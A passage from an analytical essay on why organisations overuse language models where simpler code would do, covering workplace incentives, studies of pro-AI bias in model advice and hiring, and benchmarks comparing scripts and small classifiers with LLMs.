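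There is also an economic argument for companies to encourage employees to experiment with AI. An employee who spends an afternoon testing it on an unfamiliar task is the only one who loses time if it fails, but colleagues share the benefit if it works. Without encouragement, employees will therefore experiment less than is best for the company. Models also improve quickly, so someone who gave up on using AI for a task a year ago may be wrong about it now.

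Shopify's experience suggests how to encourage employees to try AI without paying for waste. Thawar, its head of engineering, told Gergely that the company had renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Shopify automatically cuts off access if someone's spending jumps within a day, which has caught runaway agents and exposed faults in the company's own systems. Thawar also asks the heaviest users what they are building, which would be awkward for anyone using tokens for show. This account comes from an executive describing their own programme, but the design addresses the problem Goodhart's law describes.

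A company that wants to learn what AI is good for needs to hear about the failures too, but a minimum quota for AI use gives employees a reason to hide them. Some mandates may not be meant for learning. A consultant quoted in Korn Ferry's *Use AI on the Job* attributes the mandates to "a massive push to prove that AI investments made sense".

### From employees' tools to products

Besides tokenmaxxing, which is not itself design overreliance, some employers reward staff for building AI into systems that other people use. Barth reports that Conductor, a digital marketing firm with 300 employees, rates each employee's AI competency from one to five. Top scores go to people who create AI-powered workflows that improve their colleagues' results.

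If the refund shop had such a scheme, an employee who used a model to compute refund amounts could score higher than one who wrote a line of code to compare two dates, even if the code worked better. Nobody seems to have studied whether schemes like Conductor's have this effect.

Ludicity's *AI Mania Is Eviscerating Global Decision-Making* (2026), an essay by a software consultant, describes companies where it has become dangerous to suggest that AI might not solve a problem. One executive produced a technical strategy centred entirely on AI for an organisation with more than $2 billion in revenue, then admitted never having used an AI tool. The essay also quotes someone whose division switched to building products for AI agents, then discovered that only ten users had ever tried them.

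A Ludicity essay argues that executives, employees, vendors and consultants all have something to lose by admitting that an AI project has failed, so a company can keep approving similar projects without learning how the earlier ones went. In the essay, a consultant reports that every AI project the team had seen in 18 months was failing. This count is less useful than the argument about incentives, because the essay is openly polemical and a consultant's contacts are not a random sample of companies. The essay also attributes many of the failures to poor management of software projects in general.

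### Investors, customers and exaggerated claims

Investors have paid more for companies with fashionable names before. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied companies that added ".com" or a similar term to their names during the internet boom. They found that the companies' shares beat the market by about 74% over the ten days around when the name change was announced, and that the effect was similar for companies that did little business online.

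AI start-ups raised 15% to 50% more in a funding round than other software companies did, according to a 2019 report by MMC Ventures, a London investment firm. The firm also examined 2,830 European start-ups that others had classified as AI companies, and for about 40% of them it found no evidence that AI was important to the product. The funding comparison doesn't establish that the AI label caused the difference, because AI companies may have differed in other ways. Both findings predate ChatGPT.

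Regulators have since brought cases over exaggerated claims about AI, a practice known as "AI washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission said Delphia had advertised that it fed clients' data into AI that predicted which companies would succeed, when it had no such system. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, alleging that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines did so by hand.

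These cases suggest that some founders and managers expected claims about AI to bring in money. They are not examples of design overreliance, because the companies allegedly used less AI than they claimed. But a company can get the same benefit legally by adding a real model call that its product doesn't need. Enforcement against false claims doesn't discourage this and could even encourage it.

Consumers may be less impressed by AI than investors are. In experiments published by Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu in 2024, groups of US adults read product descriptions that differed only in whether they mentioned artificial intelligence. Those who saw the term were less willing to buy, especially when a mistake could have serious consequences, as with a medical device. The participants stated intentions rather than spending money, and businesses choosing software may react differently. Still,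 the results give reason to doubt that companies add AI simply because customers want it.

### Résumé-driven development

Developers' hopes for their next job can influence how they design software. Programmers joke about "résumé-driven development", which means choosing a technology because it will look good in a job application. Fritzsch, Wyrich and colleagues tested the idea in *Résumé-Driven Development* (2021), a survey of 591 software professionals. Of these, 130 answered as people involved in hiring and 558 as people in technical roles, with some answering as both.

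In the hiring group, 60% agreed that trends influenced the jobs they advertised. In the technical group, 82% believed that using trending technologies at work made them more attractive to employers. These beliefs can reinforce each other when employers list a fashionable tool to attract applicants and applicants learn it because it is listed. The tool's popularity in job adverts can then look like evidence that companies need it.

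The survey measured beliefs, not designs. A developer can think that experience with language models is good for a career and still write a database query where one is enough. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it describes a general industry habit rather than a reaction to AI. Still, the incentive applies easily to model calls, because the developer who adds one takes the experience to the next job while the company has to maintain the call. Where an employer uses a language model to screen applicants, the screening may also favour people who trust AI.

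### The 95% failure rate

If these incentives lead companies to start AI projects for poor reasons, many of those projects should fail. People often cite *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally, Pease and colleagues at MIT's Project NANDA, as proof that many do fail. Its headline finding is that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI.

From January to June 2025, the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. They estimated that 60% of organisations had investigated an AI tool built or bought for a specific task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into successful use. They counted a tool as successful if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

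The 95% therefore includes many organisations that never tried such a tool. By these figures, one in four of those that ran a pilot succeeded (5% out of 20%), which is a much less striking result. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT did better: 50% of organisations piloted them and 40% adopted them. The report also found that employees at about 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, and any benefit from that is unlikely to appear in a company's accounts.

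Another weakness is that the organisations were not chosen at random. The report describes its figures as only "directionally accurate" because they rest on interviews, not company records. An unmeasured benefit could also count as no benefit. Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report concludes that companies need AI systems that remember and learn, so the project had an interest in showing that existing tools fell short. Models have also improved a great deal since early 2025.

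The study did not compare the AI tools with simpler methods, but it found that companies gave the largest share of their AI budgets to sales and marketing, partly because results there were easy to show to a board. The better returns often came from back-office work. If this is right, the need to demonstrate success influenced where companies used AI, as well as how much they used.

### When nobody owns the outcome

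Fear of blame, by contrast, discourages companies from adding AI. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told people. The sum was only about 800 Canadian dollars, but any company that lets a model answer customers has reason to ask who will be responsible for the model's mistakes.

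Varad Vishwarupe and colleagues at Oxford found that teams do ask whether to use a language model. For *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, they conducted 33 interviews of about an hour each, covering a consumer technology company, a business software provider and a search company. They asked about specific situations in which a team had considered a model, including who was responsible and how people reviewed the output. These questions may partly explain why responsibility was prominent in the answers, but the interviewers did not bring up the distinction between tools and teammates. They later checked and refined their interpretation with 15 of the participants.

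Participants hesitated when a model contributed to the judgement itself and nobody could say who would answer for an error. Teams tried to fix this by narrowing the model's task or adding a review step. When responsibility stayed unclear, they often dropped the model, even if they thought it would improve performance. One engineer attributed the breakthrough to "making the role clearer" rather than to improving the model.

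The researchers don't report how many projects ended this way, and they caution that start-ups and public bodies may behave differently from large, established firms. Unclear responsibility is also a different problem from unnecessary use of a model. A team could reject a model that was the best tool for the job because nobody wanted to answer for its mistakes. It could also approve a model call to look up an order by its number because a named manager owns the result, without anyone asking whether a database query would be enough.

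## Do language models themselves recommend more AI?

Developers often ask a language model how to build something before they start. Coding agents also make many design choices without being asked, so a person who requests a feature may never hear about the alternatives. If models tend to recommend AI, their advice could cause designs to drift toward it even in a team with no habits or incentives that favor it. Researchers have found signs of this bias in models' advice about careers and start-ups, salary estimates and screening of job applicants. It is less clear whether the bias extends to software design.

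### AI in lists of recommendations

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) ran three experiments on the same 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the first, they sent each model 100 prompts that didn't mention AI. Each prompt asked for five ranked recommendations on what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose or what kind of start-up to found.

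AI appeared in 75% of the lists, and when it appeared it usually came first, with an average rank of 1.23. It was in about 99% of the lists on start-ups and on study, 61% of those on careers and 41% of those on investment. The rate for individual models ranged from 57% to 86%.

Trabelsi and colleagues call this result "prominence" rather than bias because nobody knows how often AI should appear in such lists. AI may be a good answer to a question about the best start-up sectors right now. The wording probably mattered too, since every prompt asked for the top, best or most promising options at present. The researchers cite another paper, still under review, which found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

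The start-up prompts are the most relevant to developers, since some were requests for the best software ideas. But they didn't cover how to build the software, and a model that suggests founding an AI tutoring company might still use one line of ordinary code to compare two dates.

### Estimates that researchers could check

In the other two experiments, the models estimated numbers that appear in US government records. For the first, the researchers took 1,002 AI jobs from employers' applications to hire skilled foreign workers. They matched them with 1,002 other jobs from the same year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models overestimated the salaries of the AI jobs by 11.0% on average and those of the matched jobs by 3.5%, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. All 11 models erred in the same direction.

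The researchers then swapped the job titles within 495 matched pairs and changed nothing else. Giving a job the AI-related title raised the estimated salary by about 10%, although the recorded salaries of the AI jobs in these pairs were only 2.7% higher. The title must have caused the increase, but because the whole title changed, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the word "AI".

Trabelsi and colleagues call these results bias because the records provide a benchmark, and the matched jobs show how much the models overestimate salaries in general. But the benchmark is the prevailing wage, a standard rate for an occupation, place and level, and employers can pay more than that. If they pay an especially large premium for machine-learning skills, some of the apparent overestimate would reflect actual pay.

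The last experiment avoids this problem. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials colleges awarded in AI and in related subjects such as cybersecurity and computer science. They overestimated the AI figures by about 28% more than the others (uncertainty range 13% to 46%). Because the comparison subjects were also in computing, general enthusiasm for technology is an unlikely explanation.

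Many of the true numbers were small, which makes the 28% difference harder to interpret. In 209 of the 608 records, the programme made no awards that year. The researchers added one to both the estimate and the true number to avoid dividing by zero, so a guess of one award where there were none counts as a doubling. Among programmes with a record for the previous year, the difference was about 15%.

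A model that overestimates what AI jobs pay could also overestimate how much a model call would improve a refund system, but these experiments do not test that. The researchers also switched off or minimised the models' reasoning where they could, but a developer planning a system may well leave it on.

### Applicants who want to check the output

Companies also use language models to help choose the people who will design their systems. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour applicants who trust AI. They took 566 real résumés and had GPT-4o rewrite each applicant's introduction in four ways. One version expressed confidence in AI, and a sceptical one emphasised checking its output and keeping people in charge of decisions. A neutral version treated AI as a routine tool, and the last did not mention it.

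Seven models then chose between pairs of versions of the same résumé. Each score below is the percentage of comparisons the first version won, minus the percentage it lost. With no ties, a score of 80 means the first version won 90% of its comparisons.

| Comparison | Range across seven models | GPT-4o | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting over sceptical | 42 to 81 | 81 | 45 |
| Neutral over sceptical | 16 to 81 | 79 | 72 |
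| No mention of AI over sceptical | 6 to 62 | 13 | 62 |
| Trusting over neutral | −34 to 37 | 37 | −2 |

The most consistent result is that every model ranked the sceptical applicants last, even though their introductions were professional and constructive. The models often justified this by describing the other version as more "efficient" or "strategic". A team worried about design overreliance might want to hire the sceptical applicants. Expressing trust in AI did not reliably beat a neutral attitude, and Gemini 3 Flash clearly preferred the neutral version.

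This bias would matter less in real hiring than the scores suggest, because the two résumés were otherwise identical and even a slight preference could decide every comparison. When Mao and colleagues compared different applicants for the same kind of job, the score for trusting over sceptical applicants fell below 8 for six of the seven models and to 19 for Claude 3 Haiku. They conclude that the bias is generally too small to override real differences in qualifications.

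Telling the model to ignore applicants' attitudes to AI did not reliably reduce its bias. When the researchers told GPT-4o to disregard enthusiasm or scepticism about AI unless it showed relevant competence, its preference for applicants who never mentioned AI over sceptical ones rose from 13 to 82.

### Boards with scripted attitudes

Mao and colleagues also simulated what might happen if such hiring filled a company's board with people who trust AI. GPT-4o played every member of four five-person boards, one board for each of the four attitudes, and each board voted on 154 short business proposals. Some proposals contained a fatal flaw visible in the text, such as a breach of regulations or contradictory figures. All the boards received the same analysis of each proposal.

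The AI-trusting board approved 86.5% of the flawed proposals, the neutral board 77.0%, the board whose members never mentioned AI 51.4%, and the sceptical board 14.9%. Every board approved at least 97.5% of the sound proposals, so the sceptical board was not rejecting everything. The trusting board approved every flawed proposal to hand executive decisions to AI, compared with 72% of flawed proposals about ordinary operations.

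The prompts specified these attitudes. The prompt for sceptical members described them as people who advocate manual verification and consider human oversight "non-negotiable", while the prompt for trusting members described human judgement as often inconsistent, slow or biased. Unsurprisingly, the sceptical members looked harder for mistakes, and part of the result is GPT-4o following instructions.

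This simulation shows that a paragraph about attitudes is enough to change a model's decisions when the proposals and the analysis stay the same. The decisions changed almost entirely on the flawed proposals. The simulation cannot show that real directors who trust AI would overlook contradictory figures. It also does not show that screening by language models would produce a board with only one attitude, and the small effect among different applicants makes that doubtful.

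The neutral board may be more informative than the trusting one because its script did not praise AI. GPT-4o approved at least half of the flawed proposals under every script except the sceptical one. A developer who asks a model to review an AI-centred design might therefore get a more useful answer by telling it to be sceptical. This is tentative, because the result comes from one older model and none of the proposals was a software design.

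### Where a leaning could come from

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the bias but do not test them. Models may learn it from text that associates AI with growth and innovation, from training that rewards ambitious or agreeable answers, or from their own identity as AI assistants. The bias could also reinforce itself as models write more of the text that models learn from. Other researchers have tested parts of this explanation, mostly on subjects other than AI.

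Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good answers. Preference training then uses pairs of answers to teach the model what people or other models rate more highly.

There is some evidence that pretraining text about AI can affect how models behave even after later training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models pretrained on positive discussion of AI remained better aligned than baseline models after both had the same later training. But the experiment tested the models' own behavior, and a better-aligned model won't necessarily recommend AI more often.

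In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) found that preference training can change recommendations even when its data contains almost no examples of them. Across 102 models, the most common answer was Chrome when they were asked to name a browser, but Firefox when they were asked to recommend one. Parikh traced similar differences through three sets of open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Preference training raised the probability of picking the typically recommended brand over the famous one by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet a search of the 260,000 answer pairs used to train one set found only three recommendations of these brands among the answers marked as better.

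Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the models that judged which answers were better. A leaning toward AI could arise the same way, and searching the training data for praise of AI would not reveal it. However, preference training mostly moved recommendations away from the obvious brand and toward a smaller or more specialised one. AI is probably the most obvious answer to a question about what is promising now, so a similar effect would more likely move recommendations away from it.

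Training can also exaggerate an imbalance in the data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers from pairs of groups that disagreed, such as Democrats and Republicans. When one group supplied most of the answers, the models sided with it more often than its share of the data would suggest. If assistants' training data contains more enthusiasm than doubt about AI, training could magnify the enthusiasm. When the models in the study reasoned before answering, their answers matched the proportions in the data much more closely. Trabelsi and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum, so developers who leave it on might see a weaker leaning toward AI.

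Models may also recommend AI because they tend to agree with the user. A developer who asks how to use AI for refunds has already suggested the answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that models already give some extra weight to a user's opinion after pretraining. Later training greatly increased that weight in the OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama 3.1 family. This tendency could strengthen a developer's existing preference for AI, but it cannot explain the lists of recommendations in the first experiment, where the prompts did not mention AI.

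The evidence is mixed on whether models favor their own company's products. When Parikh asked for a recommended AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. That is a preference for one AI product over another, not for AI over ordinary code. It also does not seem to extend to all of a company's products, because Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did.

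Mao and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of identity when they told GPT-4o to act as a human recruitment expert instead of an AI résumé screener. Its preference for trusting over sceptical applicants barely changed, from 81 to 79. The role assigned in the prompt therefore seems to matter little, at least for GPT-4o, though an identity learned in training could still have an effect.

### What coding assistants choose

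Neither Trabelsi and colleagues nor Mao and colleagues asked models to design software. Related research on coding assistants has looked at which libraries and services they choose, but it doesn't establish whether the assistants add model calls that a function could replace.

Language models sometimes add familiar tools that a task doesn't need, which looks like the law of the instrument. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on several hundred Python tasks. In up to 45% of cases, the models used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, when the task did not require it and the reference solution did not use it. The results were similar with different prompt wordings, but the main prompts told the models to use an external library, which invited unnecessary use. The models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude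 3.5 Sonnet, are also old now.

Twist and colleagues found that the technologies a model recommended in words were a weak guide to the ones it used in code, so it is risky to use studies of advice to predict what a coding agent will build. A model could recommend AI in conversation and then write a plain function, or recommend a plain function and then use AI.

Choosing a familiar tool can also be sensible for an individual team if its assistant writes better code with it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency*, compared code that six models wrote using 170 libraries and found that its quality could differ by up to 84% between libraries that did similar jobs. They worry that such differences will push developers toward a small set of technologies.

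Newer models seem to choose outside tools less often. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* describes a benchmark in which Claude Code handled open-ended requests such as "add caching" in four small projects. Claude Code wrote its own code instead of choosing an existing tool in 11% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21% with Claude Fable 5. For caching, which means storing results for reuse, the share rose from zero to 57%. Fable's explanation in one project was that a small cache in the program's own memory suited software running as a single process.

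Amplifying sells benchmarks of this kind to companies that make developer tools, so it benefits if those companies worry about what coding agents choose. Its earlier study, *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), found that custom code was the most common single choice, appearing in 12 of 20 categories of tool. None of the 20 categories was AI, so neither study shows how often the agent would add a model call. The results are evidence against the idea that coding agents always choose the heavier option. Agents from other companies may behave differently, and Amplifying reports that OpenAI's Dots agent defaults to OpenAI's own platform when it builds apps.

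When asked to add a sign-in system, Fable wrote its own code instead of using an outside service. One reason it gave was that the service needed an account and access keys that only the user could create. Language model providers have the same requirement, so a coding agent might be less likely to add the first model call to a project than to add more once the key is there. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the refund task in an empty project and again in one that already contains a key.

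Standard tests of coding agents would not detect whether an agent used a language model where ordinary code would do. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) points out that most of them check whether the code works, not whether it needed a new library. An agent that wrote code to look up orders with a language model would pass as long as the code found the right ones. Microsoft's advice to write a function where possible is for developers, and it does not show what a coding agent will do when a developer leaves the choice to it.

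*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents can build other agents. Every task already called for an agent, so the benchmark cannot show whether the coding agents would have suggested something simpler. It does show that a developer who follows advice to build an agent can end up with one that works poorly. On tasks that started from scratch, the best coding agent averaged 19 points out of 100 when the researchers tested its work on new cases. Even the agents that scored 90 or more on the example cases averaged about 10 on the new ones.

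## Where do simpler methods do as well as a language model?

Advice to use a language model is bad only if a simpler method would have done the job as well, which can be tested by trying both on the same cases. Several researchers published such comparisons in 2025 and 2026. Simpler methods did as well or better on some kinds of cases and much worse on others, sometimes within a single system.

### A script that sells train tickets

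*MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) tested whether language models could make the decisions of a metro ticket machine. These machines normally follow rules that programmers wrote in advance, so a new fare or a station closure can require a code change, testing and a software release. In the benchmark, a model reads a plain-language description of the metro system, calls tools such as a route planner and a fare calculator, and submits what the machine should display and sell. In one case, a passenger wants to cross from Oakland to San Francisco while seismic work has closed the tunnel under the bay. The model has to detect the closure, find a route to a station before the tunnel, and direct the passenger to a free replacement bus.

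As a baseline, Hendriks wrote a script that always calls the route planner, then calls the fare calculator, then submits the result. It also reads labelled fields that give service times and disruptions. On 238 test cases, the script scored 77.1% of the available points. Twenty of the 23 ranked models scored higher, and the best, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, scored 92.0%. The gap between the script and the models varied with the kind of case.

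| Kind of case | Script | Best of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | 93.5 | 97.7 |
| Fares | 91.7 | 97.7 |
| Policy | 73.3 | 96.9 |
| Accessibility | 69.7 | 91.1 |
| Time | 52.1 | 87.2 |

The last column shows the highest score in each row among the seven models that Hendriks broke down by category. No model had the top score in all five rows. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was best on routes but scored only 68.6 in the time category. The bottom two rows are based on about 20 cases each.

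The script did well on routes and fares because those cases require little more than passing on what a tool returns. The models call the same tools, so ordinary code computes the fare in either design. A model is worth using when the rules have changed, when a passenger has particular needs, or when several complications occur together.

The result for time is a weaker argument for using a model than it seems. To check whether a station is still open, ordinary code only has to compare two times, which it can do exactly if somebody writes the check. Hendriks wanted to estimate how far a fixed sequence of tool calls could get, and did not test the software of a real ticket machine, which programmers may have refined for years. The scoring also widens the gap between the script and the best model, because it includes components such as the quality of the advice to the passenger, where a short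 script is at a disadvantage. On the components that code can check exactly, such as the route and the fare, the script earned 84.6% and the best model 93.6%.

A smaller model can also be the simpler method. Hendriks gave a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) extra training on 600 worked examples. The resulting model takes up 2.6 gigabytes. It scored 91.3% on the exactly checked components, level with GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting.

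### Letting a model choose but not write

Developers can also split a single step between code and a model. Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, did this for agents that operate medical-imaging and biomedical software. The agents run on local computers because sending patient data to an outside provider can break privacy rules. Each agent turns a request into a tool call by naming a tool and filling in its settings. A language model that writes the whole call may include a value that nobody gave it.

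Tzanis and Klontzas use a decision model, which gives a probability to each option on a list and writes no text. It first picks a tool, or "none of these". Ordinary code then reads the tool's settings from its specification and searches the request for possible values, such as numbers, file names and quoted phrases. The code also converts units by fixed rules. For each setting, the decision model picks one of these values or the option that the request does not specify one. If a required value is missing, the program prompts the user for it with a fixed message.

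Two researchers at the University of Crete and the Karolinska Institute tested six decision models against nine language models on 1,952 requests. The best decision model got 93.9% of requests entirely right, and the best language model got 91.3%. The decision models made 10,888 calls, none of which contained an invented value, while 5.5% to 19.7% of the language models' calls did.

That zero follows from the design, because a system that can only choose from a list of values cannot invent one, though it can still choose the wrong one. The accuracy comparison is more informative, but Tzanis and Klontzas designed the system, devised most of the requests, and took the other 123 from their own earlier papers. They also gave the language models no instructions beyond the request.

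A separate set of 174 requests left out a required value. The new system handled at least 86% of them correctly, while no language model exceeded 5.7%. But an answer counted as correct only if it called the right tool and left the missing value blank, so a language model that asked the user for the value would have been marked wrong. The most accurate language model did make a real error in 27.6% of these cases by inventing the missing value.

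The decision models still have between 4 and 35 billion parameters, and five of the six are adapted from language models in the comparison. All the models ran on one local graphics card, so the test excluded the strongest commercial ones. The results support giving a model a narrower job rather than removing the model. In the refund shop, ordinary code could list every number in the email that fits the shop's order format, and a model could pick the one the customer is complaining about. It might pick wrongly if the email mentions two orders, but it could not return a number that the customer never wrote.

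### Grading by rule and by model

Developers often use one language model to check another's work. *DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared such model judges with ordinary code. In this benchmark from the Chinese technology company Tencent, agents write programs that transform company data. For each of the 100 tasks, experts wrote a grading script that checks the resulting tables in a live database. The model judges, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, graded the same work by Claude Opus 4.8 as the scripts did, using written versions of the same marking schemes.

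The scripts gave the work an average score of 74.3 out of 100, compared with 82.1 from GLM 5.2 and 84.4 from DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model judges also gave different scores when they graded the same work again. One judge gave an item 291% of the maximum score, an error that a single line of code would prevent.

Meng and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that rule-based grading is irreplaceable. They treated the scripts' grades as correct, so no judge could score higher than the scripts. The scripts also ran the agent's work, while the judges only read about it, and a judge that could query the database might have done better.

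One of their most striking figures is probably a mistake. They report that the judges more than tripled the marks for the agent's working process, from 22.2 to about 75. But the scripts' marks for process (22.2) and results (52.1) add up to their overall mark of 74.3, which suggests that these are points towards the total, not scores out of 100. Process counts for 30 points in most of the tasks, and 22.2 out of 30 is 74%, almost the same as the judges' mark. If so, the judges were too generous only about the results, where running the code matters most.

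Model judges are harder to replace when the question has no exact answer. In Hendriks's benchmark, ordinary code scores most of the components, but Claude Haiku 4.5 helps score six, including whether the machine responded safely and advised the passenger well. Hendriks and a second person each rated 100 items, most of which Haiku had helped score. The automated score matched Hendriks's rating 82% of the time and the second person's 69%. The two people matched each other 76% of the time, and it is hard to write an exact rule for a question on which two careful people disagree that often.

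### Sorting text

For the refund shop's classification step, the usual alternative to a language model is a small classifier. This is a program that learns from labelled examples which words go with which category. The simplest kinds, such as naive Bayes and logistic regression, do little more than count words and weight them.

Gupta (2026) sorted employees' IT requests in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*. Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) sorted news articles, discussion posts and product reviews in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* For each test, the table compares a word-counting classifier with a language model given only a prompt. The language model is Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of four, for the IT requests and Qwen3.6-27B for the rest.

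| Task | Labelled examples for the classifier | Word-counting classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT requests, 8 categories | 33,486 | 84.7% | 47.7% |
| News articles, 4 topics | 10,000 | 89.1% | 89.0% |
| Discussion posts, 20 topics | 11,314 | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| Product reviews, positive or negative | 10,000 | 88.2% | 98.0% |

The comparison on IT requests is the least fair of the four. The classifier learned from 33,486 past requests what belongs under labels such as "Miscellaneous" and "Internal Project". The language models saw at most 24 examples and no category definitions, and a new employee given so little information might also have done badly. Gupta acknowledges this, and tested only small or inexpensive models. The gap still illustrates that when categories follow an organisation's own habits, past examples contain information that the category names do not.

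Without examples, a model can judge whether a product review is positive, because the answer depends much less on local habits. Sada and colleagues suspect that the models had also seen these reviews in training, since the collection has been public for years. On a sentiment task that the model was less likely to have seen, naive Bayes scored 81.7% and the model 73.0%.

On the two topic tasks, naive Bayes needed about 10,000 labelled examples to roughly match the model. A shop with 200 labelled emails has far fewer than that. *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning* (2025) also notes that simple classifiers get worse when examples are scarce or some categories are much rarer than others.

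Using a bigger model did not change the result. Sada and colleagues tested five language models, from 27 billion to a trillion parameters, and none scored above 89.0% on the news articles. They tested each model on only 500 texts, so differences of less than about three points could be chance. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with small neural networks on four standard tasks. The small networks were competitive and often better, but they were trained on 25,000 to 560,000 labelled examples per task.

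A project can also use both methods. Sada and colleagues used naive Bayes for the texts it could classify with high confidence and sent the rest to a language model. For product reviews, sending 43% of the texts to the language model gave 97.2% accuracy, close to the language model's 97.8% alone. For news articles, sending 24% gave 89.6%, slightly better than either method alone in that test, though the researchers seem to have picked the confidence cut-off after seeing the results.

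This arrangement works only if the classifier tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Gupta's word-counting classifier misrouted 15.3% of requests when it handled all of them, but only 3.5% when it passed the least certain ones, about 30% of the total, to a person. Gupta also prompted the language models to rate their own confidence. GPT-4o-mini, when given examples, gave its confidence as 100% for every request but classified only 46% of them correctly.

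### How a weak baseline flatters a method

Suppose the refund shop finds that a language model labels 95% of emails correctly and a list of keywords labels 70%. The model is 25 points better than the keywords, but if a classifier trained on past emails would have reached 93%, the model is only two points better than that classifier. A team can choose a weak comparison like this without meaning to mislead anyone, because a team that spends three months on its new method and an afternoon on the alternative will usually find that the new method is better.

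In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a published improvement a better baseline can recover. They took 36 papers from Nature, Science, Cell and related journals that proposed new deep-learning methods. The papers were about scientific predictions, for example about proteins and materials, not about the language models that developers put into software. For each paper, Claude Opus 5 wrote an alternative that could not use pretrained networks or a graphics processor and had to finish running within 30 minutes.

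Ellington and colleagues then compared three scores. One came from a trivial predictor, which might always give the most common answer, and the others from the new baseline and the published method. They defined the strength of the baseline as

(baseline − trivial) ÷ (published − trivial).

If the trivial predictor scores 50, the published method 90 and the baseline 88, the baseline's strength is 38 ÷ 40, or 95%. The median strength across the 36 papers was 95.5%. In 12 of them, the baseline equalled or beat the published method. In six others, all of which used raw data such as sequences or atomic coordinates, the baseline recovered less than half of the improvement.

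Some of these baselines were not very simple, since 47 of the 157 working scripts used a neural-network library. Claude could also see the score it had to match for most tasks, and its training data may have included some of the papers. But other researchers had found weak baselines by hand in single fields. Ellington and colleagues cite a comparison of forecasting methods in which one-layer linear models beat much more complex networks on nine datasets. In another comparison, none of seven deep-learning models predicted how cells respond to genetic changes better than simple baselines did.

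The causes of weak baselines also apply to AI-centred software, though the 95.5% figure is not an estimate for it. Scientists have reviewers who may ask for a better comparison, but often nobody asks a developer who adds a model call for any comparison. A coding model produced most of the experiment's baselines in a single attempt, so a software team could have an assistant write a baseline to compare with its own model call before deciding which to keep.

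Simple methods can also look better than they are when the language model is set up poorly. Gupta tested language models without giving them definitions of the categories, and Tzanis and Klontzas tested theirs without instructions. Researchers have a reason to neglect the method they hope will do worse, whether they favor AI or set out to show that people overuse language models.

### Fixed rules, changing inputs and judgement

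Ordinary code does best when somebody can state the whole rule in advance, as with a fare table or a refund policy that depends only on dates. The rule defines the correct answer, so a language model can at best match the code. Exact answers also make testing easy. If the policy allows refunds for 30 days, a programmer who checks days 29, 30 and 31 can be fairly sure about the other days.

Language models have an advantage when wording varies, as in the refund emails, and when a case is unforeseen. If a street festival blocks one of a station's exits, a script with no rule for festivals will ignore the closure, while a model given the notice may suggest another exit, or one that does not exist. Code often stops with an error when it cannot handle a case, which is inconvenient but easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer.

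Simple methods also rely on inputs that stay much the same. *Baszta* (2026) describes a system for detecting harmful text in Polish, and compares a word-counting classifier with a neural network trained for the task. They scored 0.868 and 0.911 on familiar kinds of text, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.462 and 0.496 on text from a new source. The comparison didn't include a prompted language model, so we don't know whether one would have done better. A company can safely use ordinary code to read its own order records, because it controls their format, but it has no such control over how its customers write.

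A single step can need both an exact rule and judgement. Suppose a shop gives refunds "within 30 days of delivery", and a customer explains that the parcel spent a week at a neighbour's house. Deciding which day counts as delivery takes judgement, so a model could propose an answer or a clerk could decide. Once that date is set, counting the days and calculating the refund only require fixed rules.

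### The bitter lesson

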